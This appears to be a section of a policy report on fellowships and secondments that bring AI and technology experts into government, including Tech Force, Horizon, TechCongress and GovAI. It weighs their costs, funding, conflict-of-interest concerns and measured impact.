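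The scheme is small. At AISI's pay rates, $1 million would cover four to seven experienced people for a year. The fellows' year has also been unsettled, because Burnham broke up DSIT halfway through it.

### Company money and company shares

People who work for the government while a company pays or rewards them may favour that company, or appear to. In the United States, this concern is mostly about shares. OPM planned to borrow more than 100 managers from its partner companies, on unpaid leave. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, handed over in instalments across several years, and people who resign usually lose the remaining instalments.

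Federal employees may not work on matters in which they have a financial stake, and a separate law bans outside pay for government work. OPM asked whether a manager on leave could keep receiving company shares without breaking that law. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that this was possible in principle, because the company would have awarded the shares for earlier work, before nominating the manager, and would deliver them on the same schedule during any other kind of leave. The opinion advised companies to make any discretionary awards before choosing nominees. It also assumed that the managers would stay out of every matter affecting their own company.

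Critics doubt that this is enough. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that his office would never have let someone advise on AI while holding AI stock. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer.

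OPM answers that nearly anyone it would want from the private sector has deferred pay of this kind, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. It also assured the Justice Department that Tech Force staff would work on "discrete technology projects" and would not hold policymaking posts. Yet the War Force announcement offered recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The two statements may be compatible, since most of those recruits won't be managers on company leave, but OPM will find it hard to keep technical work separate from policy.

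The dispute concerned few people at first. In May, one manager was about to start at OPM and about 15 more were waiting for a place. Someone rebuilding a housing database can also stay out of company business fairly easily. That would be much harder at CAISI, where a manager on leave from OpenAI might have to avoid testing rivals' models as well as OpenAI's, because a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of the manager's shares.

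The concern in Britain is Meta's grant for the fellowship. DSIT was responsible for policy on both AI and online platforms, so Meta was paying for staff inside a department whose decisions affected it more than most companies. Meta also stood to gain if civil servants got used to building on Llama. The UK government didn't address this objection when it announced the scheme, but it did say that the money goes to the Turing Institute, that departments identify the problems, and that the fellows publish their tools for anyone to use. It also argued that open-source models could cut costs and let departments process secret documents on their own machines.

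These are decent answers to the worry that the government will come to depend on Meta, because a department can replace one open-source model with another. They do less to address the appearance that Meta has influence over the government. AISI's budget for one year is nearly ninety times Meta's grant, so the government could easily have avoided this problem by paying for the fellowship itself.

### Building software or studying AI

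In OPM's *Making Government Cool Again*, Kupor's examples of Tech Force work are AI for defence, modern applications for the tax and social security agencies, and software to reform Medicare. LawAI found a similar emphasis in the programme's list of projects, which didn't explicitly include testing frontier models. But the scheme can supply specialised researchers. OPM's *Mission Engineer* advertisement, open until 22 December 2026, offers up to $187,093 a year for simulating weapons for the Pentagon, in fields such as hypersonics and undersea warfare.

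CAISI could probably also use Tech Force to get the tours of duty that Kratsios wants for it. Its parent department has adopted the rules, which cover AI and cybersecurity, and fellows needn't count towards staffing limits if OPM agrees. The obstacle is money, because ten fellows paid $160,000 each would take up $1.6 million of CAISI's $10 million a year, before benefits. LawAI suggests that Congress pay for fellows directly. It also thinks evaluation work would attract better candidates, because such experience is rare outside government. Two years is long enough to run and improve existing tests, but probably too short to learn to lead a team.

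The DSIT secondments contribute the most to governance because the fellows advise officials who make policy, and the AI placements cover subjects such as information threats, data protection and large language models. But there are only eight AI placements, equivalent to four full-time posts if each fellow works half the week.

Governments can still learn about AI by building software. An engineer who has deployed a language model in a benefits office knows how it fails with real claimants, and a team that runs a translation model on its own machines learns to operate one without the developer's help. Departments need that knowledge to buy and use AI sensibly. But Tech Force will produce few tests of frontier models, however large it grows, unless agencies assign some of its engineers to that work.

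## The Horizon Fellowship: a nonprofit that places experts in government

The Horizon Fellowship is funded by donors, unlike US Tech Force, which pays its engineers out of agency budgets. The nonprofit that runs it, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, trains them in policy, and pays them while they work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for up to two years. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni go on to full-time jobs in policy or government, but that figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the fellowship. Since 2023, critics have accused its donors of gaining influence over AI policy through the staff they pay for.

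Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. Many of the people he met knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky. CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He describes this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview from Horizon's first year as an independent organisation.

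### From application to next job

Suppose a machine learning engineer with five years' experience wants to move into AI policy and has never worked in government. Horizon's notice for its 2027 cohort, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), sets out the steps she would go through:

1. She applies by 30 August 2026 and chooses one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Horizon asks for written answers, interviews her, checks her references and pays her to do a short work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November.
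2. From January to March 2027 she trains part-time and online, so she can keep her job. The course covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where she meets people who already work in the field.
3. In April and May she looks for a host. She decides whom to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on her applications and prepares her for interviews. The host can turn her down, but nearly every fellow finds a match and most get several offers.
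4. She starts work in the summer for a year, with the possibility of a second. The host supervises her and sets her tasks, while Horizon pays her.
5. Near the end, Horizon helps her look for a permanent job. Earlier fellows have gone to the State Department, the Pentagon and a national commission on biotechnology.

An applicant would wait about ten months between the application deadline and her first day, compared with about 100 days under the ordinary federal hiring procedure. Horizon is therefore a slow route into government for anyone an agency would hire directly, and is more useful to people agencies would otherwise overlook. For experienced candidates who want to start sooner, Horizon runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places them in executive branch offices as soon as it can.

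Fellows need the right to work in the United States, according to a notice from Rutgers University. They do not need to be citizens, but most federal posts require citizenship, so a foreign specialist is more likely to be placed at a think tank.

Horizon has raised its salaries since 2023, and the 2027 cohort is the first with a senior level.

| Level | Usual experience | First term | Base salary, 2023 | Base salary, 2027 cohort |
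| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months | none | $190,000 or more |

Each member of the 2027 cohort also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. The middle salary is about the same as the bottom of Tech Force's range, and the senior salary is close to the top. In 2023 Zwetsloot said Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The new rates are probably still low enough to avoid that, because an experienced federal technologist can earn about as much.

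Few fellows seem to test AI models. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions fellows' work on auditing AI tools for equity, on biotechnology research in Russia, and on the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. A senator's office lacks the computing power and model access to test models, but an engineer there could question a company's account of its own tests. Horizon thus mostly provides government with people who can understand and use technical findings.

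### How a nonprofit can pay someone in a federal agency

US law normally bans outside pay for government work, so the Office of Personnel Management needed a legal opinion before borrowing managers from technology companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides an exception for temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies and state and local governments, universities, and certain nonprofits that provide services such as research or education to governments.

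The agency and the outside employer sign a written agreement that describes the job and divides the costs. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. The agency may give the person a temporary federal appointment, or the person can stay on the outside employer's payroll and work for the agency "on detail", in which case the employer can pay the whole salary.

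The Act probably doesn't cover fellows in Congress, although press accounts, including the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, say it does. Its definition of a federal agency includes the executive branch, the courts and a few bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives. Those offices take fellows under House and Senate ethics rules, which allow outside sponsors to pay for fellowships that are mainly educational and don't serve the sponsor's interests.

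A person on detail to an agency has to follow most of the ethics rules that bind federal employees. They can't use the job for private gain, disclose confidential information, or work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of the organisation that employs them. Agency ethics officials can also ask them to stay out of a matter where their impartiality might reasonably be questioned.

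These rules deal mainly with financial interests. If Horizon applied for a federal grant, a fellow on its payroll would have to stay out of the decision. But a donor who wants tighter controls on chip exports may have no money at stake, and the law doesn't generally treat the donor's interests as the fellow's own. The same fellow could therefore lawfully spend a year working on export controls. The dispute over Horizon is mostly about this kind of case.

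### Who pays for Horizon

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set up the fellowship as a trial and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently and that the plan was always to turn it into a separate organisation with several funders.

It now has several, though most of the money comes from a few of them. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects US tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024:

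- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The couple are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving.
- The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $6.5 million, together 47%. Both manage funds for other donors, whose names usually don't appear in the filings.
- The other eight gave about $4.3 million between them.

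Outsiders therefore can't tell how diverse Horizon's funding is. The 47% could come from dozens of people with different views on AI, or from a few who agree with Moskovitz.

### The Career Accelerator

In April 2025, Horizon started the Career Accelerator, a part-time programme for people who aren't ready for a full-time placement or don't need one. It runs online for nine months, from September 2026 to May 2027 for the current cohort. Participants get a mentor, career advice, help with applications, notices of jobs not advertised publicly, and introductions to hiring managers. An optional training period of four to six weeks takes up to about five hours a week, and the rest of the programme usually takes less than two. These details come from the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

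Participants can also ask for up to $100,000 to cover a move to Washington, a course, or a policy job that pays little or nothing. Horizon's examples of suitable applicants range from an undergraduate who may need a few months of internship funding to a professional who needs up to a year of support between careers. Horizon has no minimum education or experience requirement, but it can't sponsor visas.

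The typical grant is much smaller than the maximum. Horizon committed about $400,000 to its first two cohorts, which had more than 60 participants, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Another version of the advertisement mentions 15 approved grants. If both describe the same grants, the average was about $27,000. Horizon wants to expand to 100 to 150 participants a year and give out more than $1 million.

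A grant of this kind could help a career more than its size suggests, because people without savings or family support can't afford an unpaid internship in Congress. But it could also go to someone who could have taken the internship anyway because their parents would have paid the rent.

### How Horizon counts its results

Horizon's own review of 2025, published in January 2026, reports 27 fellows that year, over 150 people moved into policy roles since 2022, and retention of over 90%.

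The 27 is a count of people in the programme that year, so it measures Horizon's size rather than its results.

The 150 probably aren't all fellows, because Horizon's notice for the 2027 cohort mentions a community of just "100+" fellows and alumni. The rest most likely came through the accelerator, workshops or career advice. Someone who attended a workshop and later found a job may therefore count the same as someone who spent two years in a Senate office on a Horizon salary.

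In the version that Binghamton University reprinted in July, the retention figure is the share of fellowship alumni who took full-time roles in policy and government after the fellowship ended. Think tank jobs presumably count, since Horizon treats think tanks as policy hosts. The figure counts people who took such a job, which is easier than staying in one for five years. It presumably excludes anyone who left Horizon before finding a host, though the nearly perfect matching rate suggests that few did.

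Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, gives a higher figure, reporting that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. The assessment probably dates from when Horizon had fewer alumni, and a 100% rate is more likely in a small group.

Most fellows probably stay. But Horizon looks for people who want a career in public service and will accept public salaries in the long run. If it is good at finding them, retention will be high whether or not the fellowship changes anyone's plans.

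### A worked example of counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Take 27 fellows, of whom 90% are in policy jobs some time after the fellowship. That is 24.3 people on average. To find out how many of them are there because of Horizon, one has to subtract the number who would have been in policy by then anyway:

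additional people = 27 × (90% − share who would have entered anyway)

Nobody knows that share, so the table uses three possible values. The cost column assumes that all 27 are middle-level fellows who serve one year on the 2027 terms. Each would cost $153,000 in salary, stipends and moving expenses, for a total of $4.1 million, not counting Horizon's own staff.

| Share who would have entered anyway | People in policy without Horizon | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
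| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5.4 | 18.9 | about $220,000 |
| 50% | 13.5 | 10.8 | about $380,000 |
| 80% | 21.6 | 2.7 | about $1.5 million |

Retention is 90% in every row, but the number of additional people varies by a factor of seven. If 90% of fellows would have entered anyway, Horizon could report the same retention without having added anyone.

The count of additional people doesn't account for displacement or timing. A former fellow who wins a permanent job takes it from another applicant. If half of the 10.8 additional people in the middle row displaced someone equally good, the government would gain only 5.4 experts. Horizon may also bring people in sooner. If the 13.5 people who would have entered anyway did so a year earlier because of the fellowship, they would add 13.5 years of work.

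The table also leaves out the work fellows do during the fellowship. The hosts get a combined 27 years of work from people they don't pay. Some of these offices would otherwise have had no technical adviser, and for them the year may be worth the money even if the fellow goes straight back to industry.

The available evidence suggests that well below 90% of fellows would have entered public service anyway. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter it. A participant in Horizon's short workshop on AI policy doubted they would have made the move without it, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Zwetsloot's experience at CSET also suggests that employers were turning such people away.

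All of this is weak evidence, because people are likely to speak well of an organisation that has just paid for their year in Washington, and Horizon chose which workshop comments to print. Founders Pledge recommends giving to Horizon, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. A share of about half seems plausible for people this committed and this inexperienced, but that is a guess.

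Horizon could replace the guess with a measurement by finding out where applicants who only just missed a place were working two or three years later. It must know who they are, because it interviews and tests applicants. If half of them were in policy, the middle row of the table would be roughly right. The comparison would be imperfect because the rejected applicants may have been slightly weaker than the fellows or been discouraged by the rejection. Choosing among borderline candidates by lottery would solve the first problem, but it would take several cohorts to get enough people.

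### The argument over influence

The charge that donors gain influence through Horizon's fellows became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarises the report, puts the number of fellows at more than a dozen. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had another fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

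Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Lazzaro saw the arrangement as a way for Silicon Valley to sway officials quietly from the inside. Horizon did have connections to the industry through Open Philanthropy, which had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Zwetsloot, who had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

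The Washington Examiner later argued that the influence belongs instead to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The newspaper's main example is export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow worked to support these controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

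The newspaper's other example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. He introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office had also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

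The two charges don't fit together very well. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, so a fellow who supports them is hardly serving the whole AI industry. The Banks example fits the second charge better, but it shows only that a fellow worked in the senator's office when he acted. A Republican worried about China could easily have reached the same position on his own. As with retention, we would need to know what would have happened without the fellow, and that is harder to work out here because a bill has many authors.

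Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. He uses the term more broadly than the law does, but that doesn't make him wrong, since a policy goal can motivate a donor as strongly as profit can.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for ideology, and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. It says the host decides what a fellow works on. Some facts count in its favour. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also hosted fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. As for fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot told The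 Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

This is a good answer to the claim that donors instruct fellows, which no public evidence supports. It is less convincing about subtler influence. A donor who pays for AI specialists rather than, say, housing specialists will probably get Congress to spend more time on AI, even if nobody asks the specialists about their views. Horizon also chooses the speakers who train them. And if people who worry about extreme risks are more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply, the cohort will lean that way even without screening.

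The dispute became riskier for fellows in 2026. In September the Pentagon, one of Horizon's hosts, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also attacked effective altruism. Collin Burns had already lost the top job at CAISI, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Fellows whose salaries come partly from Moskovitz's foundation could attract the same suspicion, whatever they believe.

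Public funding would remove most of the problem. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, but in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* he asks why Congress relies on outside experts when it could hire its own. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that the government needs permanent experts. Until Congress pays for more of them, an office that turns down a Horizon fellow may have to rely on briefings from AI companies, which have a more direct interest in the rules than Moskovitz does.

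Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- Horizon's grant agreements and its correspondence with large donors would show whether anyone asked for particular policies, hosts or fellows.
- An anonymous survey of applicants' views on AI before selection would show whether Horizon picks people who agree with its donors more often than it picks others.
- Records of what fellows worked on, compared with what their offices were doing before they arrived, would show whether the offices changed direction.
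- A comparison with similar offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one would help to separate the fellow's influence from the interest in AI that led the office to ask.

Horizon could publish the first itself, with its donors' consent, and run the survey with its next round of applications. The other two depend on congressional offices and agencies, which have little reason to reveal how much of their policy a temporary adviser wrote.

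## TechCongress: technologists on the staff of Congress

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places engineers, data scientists and other technologists in congressional offices, usually for ten to twelve months. Unlike Horizon, which also places people in agencies and think tanks, TechCongress works almost entirely with Congress. It had placed about 140 people by February 2026, and 35 of them had gone on to become congressional staff. Its fellows mostly help offices question companies and agencies. They don't test AI models, and there are too few of them to replace the experts Congress employed until 1995.

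### How Congress lost its own experts

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after years of complaints from members that only the executive branch had enough scientists to advise it. Committee chairs requested studies, and OTA's staff and contractors wrote them. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. The reports set out options without recommending any. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 reports and papers. In its last full year, it cost $21.3 million and could employ up to 143 people, not counting contractors.

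Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and cut OTA's funding that year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said OTA had done a good job but duplicated the work of other agencies. Other critics complained that its reports could take 18 months or more, or that it was biased against President Reagan's plan for missile defence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* says the main motive was to give the new majority the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. That is plausible, since even Packard praised the office and closing it saved very little.

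The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office mainly by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. A review ordered by Congress recommended strengthening two existing agencies instead, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a technology team in 2019 with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The office published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. The Congressional Research Service mostly gives members quick information on subjects before Congress.

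Members of Congress and committees rely on their own staff for work such as preparing questions for the next day's hearing. Neither agency supplies people to work in their offices. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that committees now have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. She blames the shortage for shallow investigations and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write.

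Few of the remaining staff can specialise in AI. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that in October 2026 no House member appeared to employ anyone to work on AI full-time. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such person for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

### How fellows and offices choose each other

Travis Moore started TechCongress in 2015, after six years working for a Democratic member of the House. He told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that he had often needed help with technical questions and couldn't find experts to ask. He modeled TechCongress on an older fellowship that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. People in Silicon Valley doubted that engineers would give up their salaries for this, but over 200 applied in three weeks for the two places in the first class, according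 to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

The 16th cohort, which started in January 2026, had 15 fellows rather than the 20 TechCongress had hoped for. Six were senior fellows, who need at least eight years' experience and serve for about a year. The other nine were early-career fellows, who usually have two to six years' experience and serve for about ten months.

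Applicants submit two essays, a technology policy memo, and a résumé with their name removed so that the first review is anonymous. Two interviews and reference checks follow. Selection takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Fellows must be US citizens, with an exception for some immigrants who arrived as children.

Fellows spend their first three weeks learning how Congress works, including how to write memos and oversight letters, and visiting universities, companies and civil society groups. They spend the next three weeks looking for an office. TechCongress arranges meetings and gives advice, but fellows choose their own office, which must agree to take them. Every fellow so far has found a place. Training and matching take up six weeks of an already short term, whereas Horizon's fellows complete both before they start work.

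Senior fellows received $96,720 a year in 2026, and early-career fellows received $6,125 a month, or about $61,000 for ten months, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Someone with eight years' experience would earn about $33,000 more as a Horizon fellow on the 2027 terms than as a TechCongress fellow.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows, split fairly evenly between the parties. Eight worked for Democrats, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. Nine covered AI. Hope Mango, for instance, covered AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics for the House committee on competition with China. Matthew McMillan worked for Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, but he covered privacy.

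### Letters, hearings and visitors

TechCongress fellows work on letters more often than on bills. In 2018 David Shorr, a consultant, interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors for TechCongress. His *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) reports that seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings with visitors to the office and only two on bills. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed.

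Supervisors found fellows especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because the fellows could tell when a claim about a technology was unrealistic. Some committee offices received such visitors almost constantly.

Three cases show what the work involves:

- A bill: Lars Erik Schonander spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee. He helped to draft proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar programme that helps small firms turn research into products.
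- A hearing: One fellow prepared a member of Congress to question Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2018. The fellow was proud of how the office did, but thought most others had questioned Zuckerberg badly because they had no technical staff.
- An agency: Another fellow noticed, within a month of starting, that a federal agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

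Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Schonander gave Roll Call his name, his committee and the subject of the bill, so readers can easily check that he was in a position to do the work, but not which proposals were his. The other two accounts come from confidential interviews with Shorr, who does not name the fellow, the office or the agency that broke the law. TechCongress' *Our Impact* also credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified, without naming anyone involved.

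Even when the fellow is known, their contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. Victoria Houed worked for Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, during the pandemic. TechCongress lists $7 billion for internet access among her key accomplishments, while Houed herself says she "got to be in the room when that happened". Her account is easier to believe, because a sum that large needs the agreement of party leaders in both chambers.

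Bills and letters carry the names of members of Congress, even when staff drafted them. One fellow told Shorr that success means "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". A fellow who does the job well may leave almost no public evidence of it, and supervisors are the best witnesses. The supervisors Shorr interviewed were very positive, and one said the fellow had made the office much faster.

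### Where fellows go next

By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 alumni had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of them were among the 14 fellows of 2025. Connor Sandagata, for example, now covers AI, export controls and permits for data centres in the office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. The count of 35 seems to include everyone who ever took such a job, so fewer probably work in Congress today.

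About a third of fellows stay in government, another third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and the rest return to industry, usually in jobs related to policy. TechCongress's *About Us* also says that over two-thirds "stay in the public sector", which fits the other figures only if nonprofits count as public. On that definition, TechCongress retains about two-thirds of its fellows, compared with Horizon's 90%. But Horizon looks for people who want a policy career, so the gap doesn't show that its training is better. Neither figure measures how many fellows would have taken such jobs without the fellowship.

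Shorr doesn't settle the question either. He says his project didn't focus on judging performance, and he put suggestions for improving TechCongress in a separate, confidential report. He also had no comparison group of similar offices without a fellow. His interviews are useful mainly as descriptions of the work. One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited their success to being more an activist than a technologist, and thought an engineer's deepest knowledge goes beyond what an office can use.

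TechCongress hopes that offices that have seen a technologist at work will pay for one themselves. The 35 hires suggest that some do. Congress also created a fellowship with the Defense Department on the same model, according to TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). But change has been slow. Moran's full-time AI post comes more than ten years after TechCongress began, and the five people hired in 2025 each cover several subjects.

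### Company money at the AAAS

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older fellowship that sends scientists to Congress and federal agencies. A supervisor told Shorr that AAAS fellows had trouble moving beyond their research specialty, while TechCongress fellows adapted better. This is one person's opinion, given to an evaluator who was working for TechCongress.

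In 2023 the AAAS added a cohort of six AI fellows for the Senate. They went to the Banking Committee and to Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). The fellows came from universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for the cohort.

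Politico reported that critics feared industry-funded staff would distract Congress from rules against biased or inaccurate AI systems. The companies had a more direct interest than Horizon's donors, because the Senate was considering rules for their products. Heinrich and Rounds were two of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, so their fellows worked close to the people who would write it.

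The AAAS answered that the five companies supplied only about 35% of the programme's funds and that scientific foundations, nonprofits and individual donors gave the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. That share would cover about two of the six fellows. The companies therefore weren't the main funders, but losing their money would still hurt the programme. Most of the association's similar programmes rely on the federal government or scientific foundations.

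Industry-linked fellows do fill a gap left by Congress's loss of technical staff, as their defenders say, but fellows with other funding could fill it equally well. Still, the companies did not necessarily get what critics feared. Wyden has long criticized large technology companies and presumably wouldn't have taken a fellow he expected to argue their case.

TechCongress avoids much of this problem. It accepts no corporate money, and no funder provides more than 25% of its budget. Fellows also have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependants. But the ban on corporate money doesn't cover people who made their money in technology. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave seed money when the first fellows started. Fellows can also bring an industry view, since many have worked for technology companies and congressional offices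 want them partly for that experience.

### Short terms and junior rank

The 2026 fellows worked in ten members' offices and five committees. Congress has 535 voting members, so fewer than 2% had a TechCongress fellow of their own that year. Congress doesn't pay the fellows' stipends, which came to about $1.1 million for the whole cohort. The program is far smaller than the Office of Technology Assessment was.

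An early-career fellow has about eight and a half months left after orientation and the search for an office, while a bill can take the full two years of a Congress. The nine early-career fellows of 2026 were due to finish in October, two months before Jay Obernolte wanted a House vote on his package of AI bills. People who spoke to Shorr said fellows were starting to work at their best after a year, when most have to leave. The same people preferred to let a fellow and an office agree on an extension rather than make every fellowship longer.

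Fellows are also junior. They can draft a letter to an agency but can't sign it or make anyone send it. Houed told Roll Call that influence depends more on leadership, committee assignments and seniority than on good ideas.

Secrecy also hinders fellows who work on AI security. TechCongress doesn't require a security clearance, and committees whose work requires one may be reluctant to take its fellows. A fellow without a clearance can't read the government's classified tests of frontier models, and CAISI stopped publishing its other assessments in June 2026.

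When a fellow leaves, the office keeps the memos but loses the person who could explain them or notice when they are out of date. The next fellow may know a different subject and can choose a different office. OTA's reports, by contrast, were available to every committee, and its permanent staff could answer questions about them years later.

Hiring the fellow solves this for a time, but congressional jobs aren't very secure. Staff in a member's office usually lose their jobs if the member loses an election. Committee staff may lose theirs when their party loses its majority, as the Republicans will in both chambers in January 2027.

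## GovAI and RAND: fellowships that train governance researchers

Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and RAND work in a think tank, where they research a question about AI policy under an experienced supervisor. No official has to read this research, whereas TechCongress fellows write memos that an office has asked for. The GovAI and RAND fellowships therefore affect government mainly through research that officials choose to use and through the jobs fellows take next. GovAI took 81 fellows in 2025 from about 18,000 applications. It says about 60% of its alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after finishing, but it is much harder to find a policy that changed because of a fellow's research.

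### Three months at GovAI

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and Washington. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, with Coefficient Giving among its funders. Its intake of fellows more than doubled, from 36 to 81. (The director's introduction to the same report gives 74.)

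On the research track in London, fellows choose their own subject. The next round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays £12,000, plus help with travel and a visa if needed, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. That is equivalent to about £52,000 a year, less than AISI's lowest technical salary. Selection took most of the second half of 2026:

1. Candidates sent in a written application by 12 July. Those who passed took an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes.
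2. In August the remaining candidates did a paid work test from home.
3. In September GovAI interviewed the finalists and checked their references.
4. It planned to announce its decisions in October, three months before the start.

GovAI doesn't require a degree. But it received more than 200 applications for each place in 2025, so the first round has to be quick, and a 20-minute test presumably eliminates some people with useful experience.

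Fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field and settling on a proposal with their supervisor, and the remaining ten carrying it out. In Washington, each fellow meets weekly with the supervisor and, separately, with a research manager, who looks after about ten fellows. The supervisor comments on the research, while the manager tracks deadlines and helps the fellow look for a job, according to GovAI's job advertisement *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. Fellows also attend seminars, question visiting experts and comment on one another's drafts. They may produce anything from a journal article to a blog post.

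GovAI added an applied track in the summer of 2026 because employers increasingly wanted people who could manage projects, run events or deal with policymakers. Applied fellows work on a project proposed by GovAI or a partner. AISI was one of the partners that summer, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Past projects include designing a training programme for policymakers and writing memos on policies under development. Applied fellows may therefore be producing work that an official is waiting for, which is not usually the case for research fellows.

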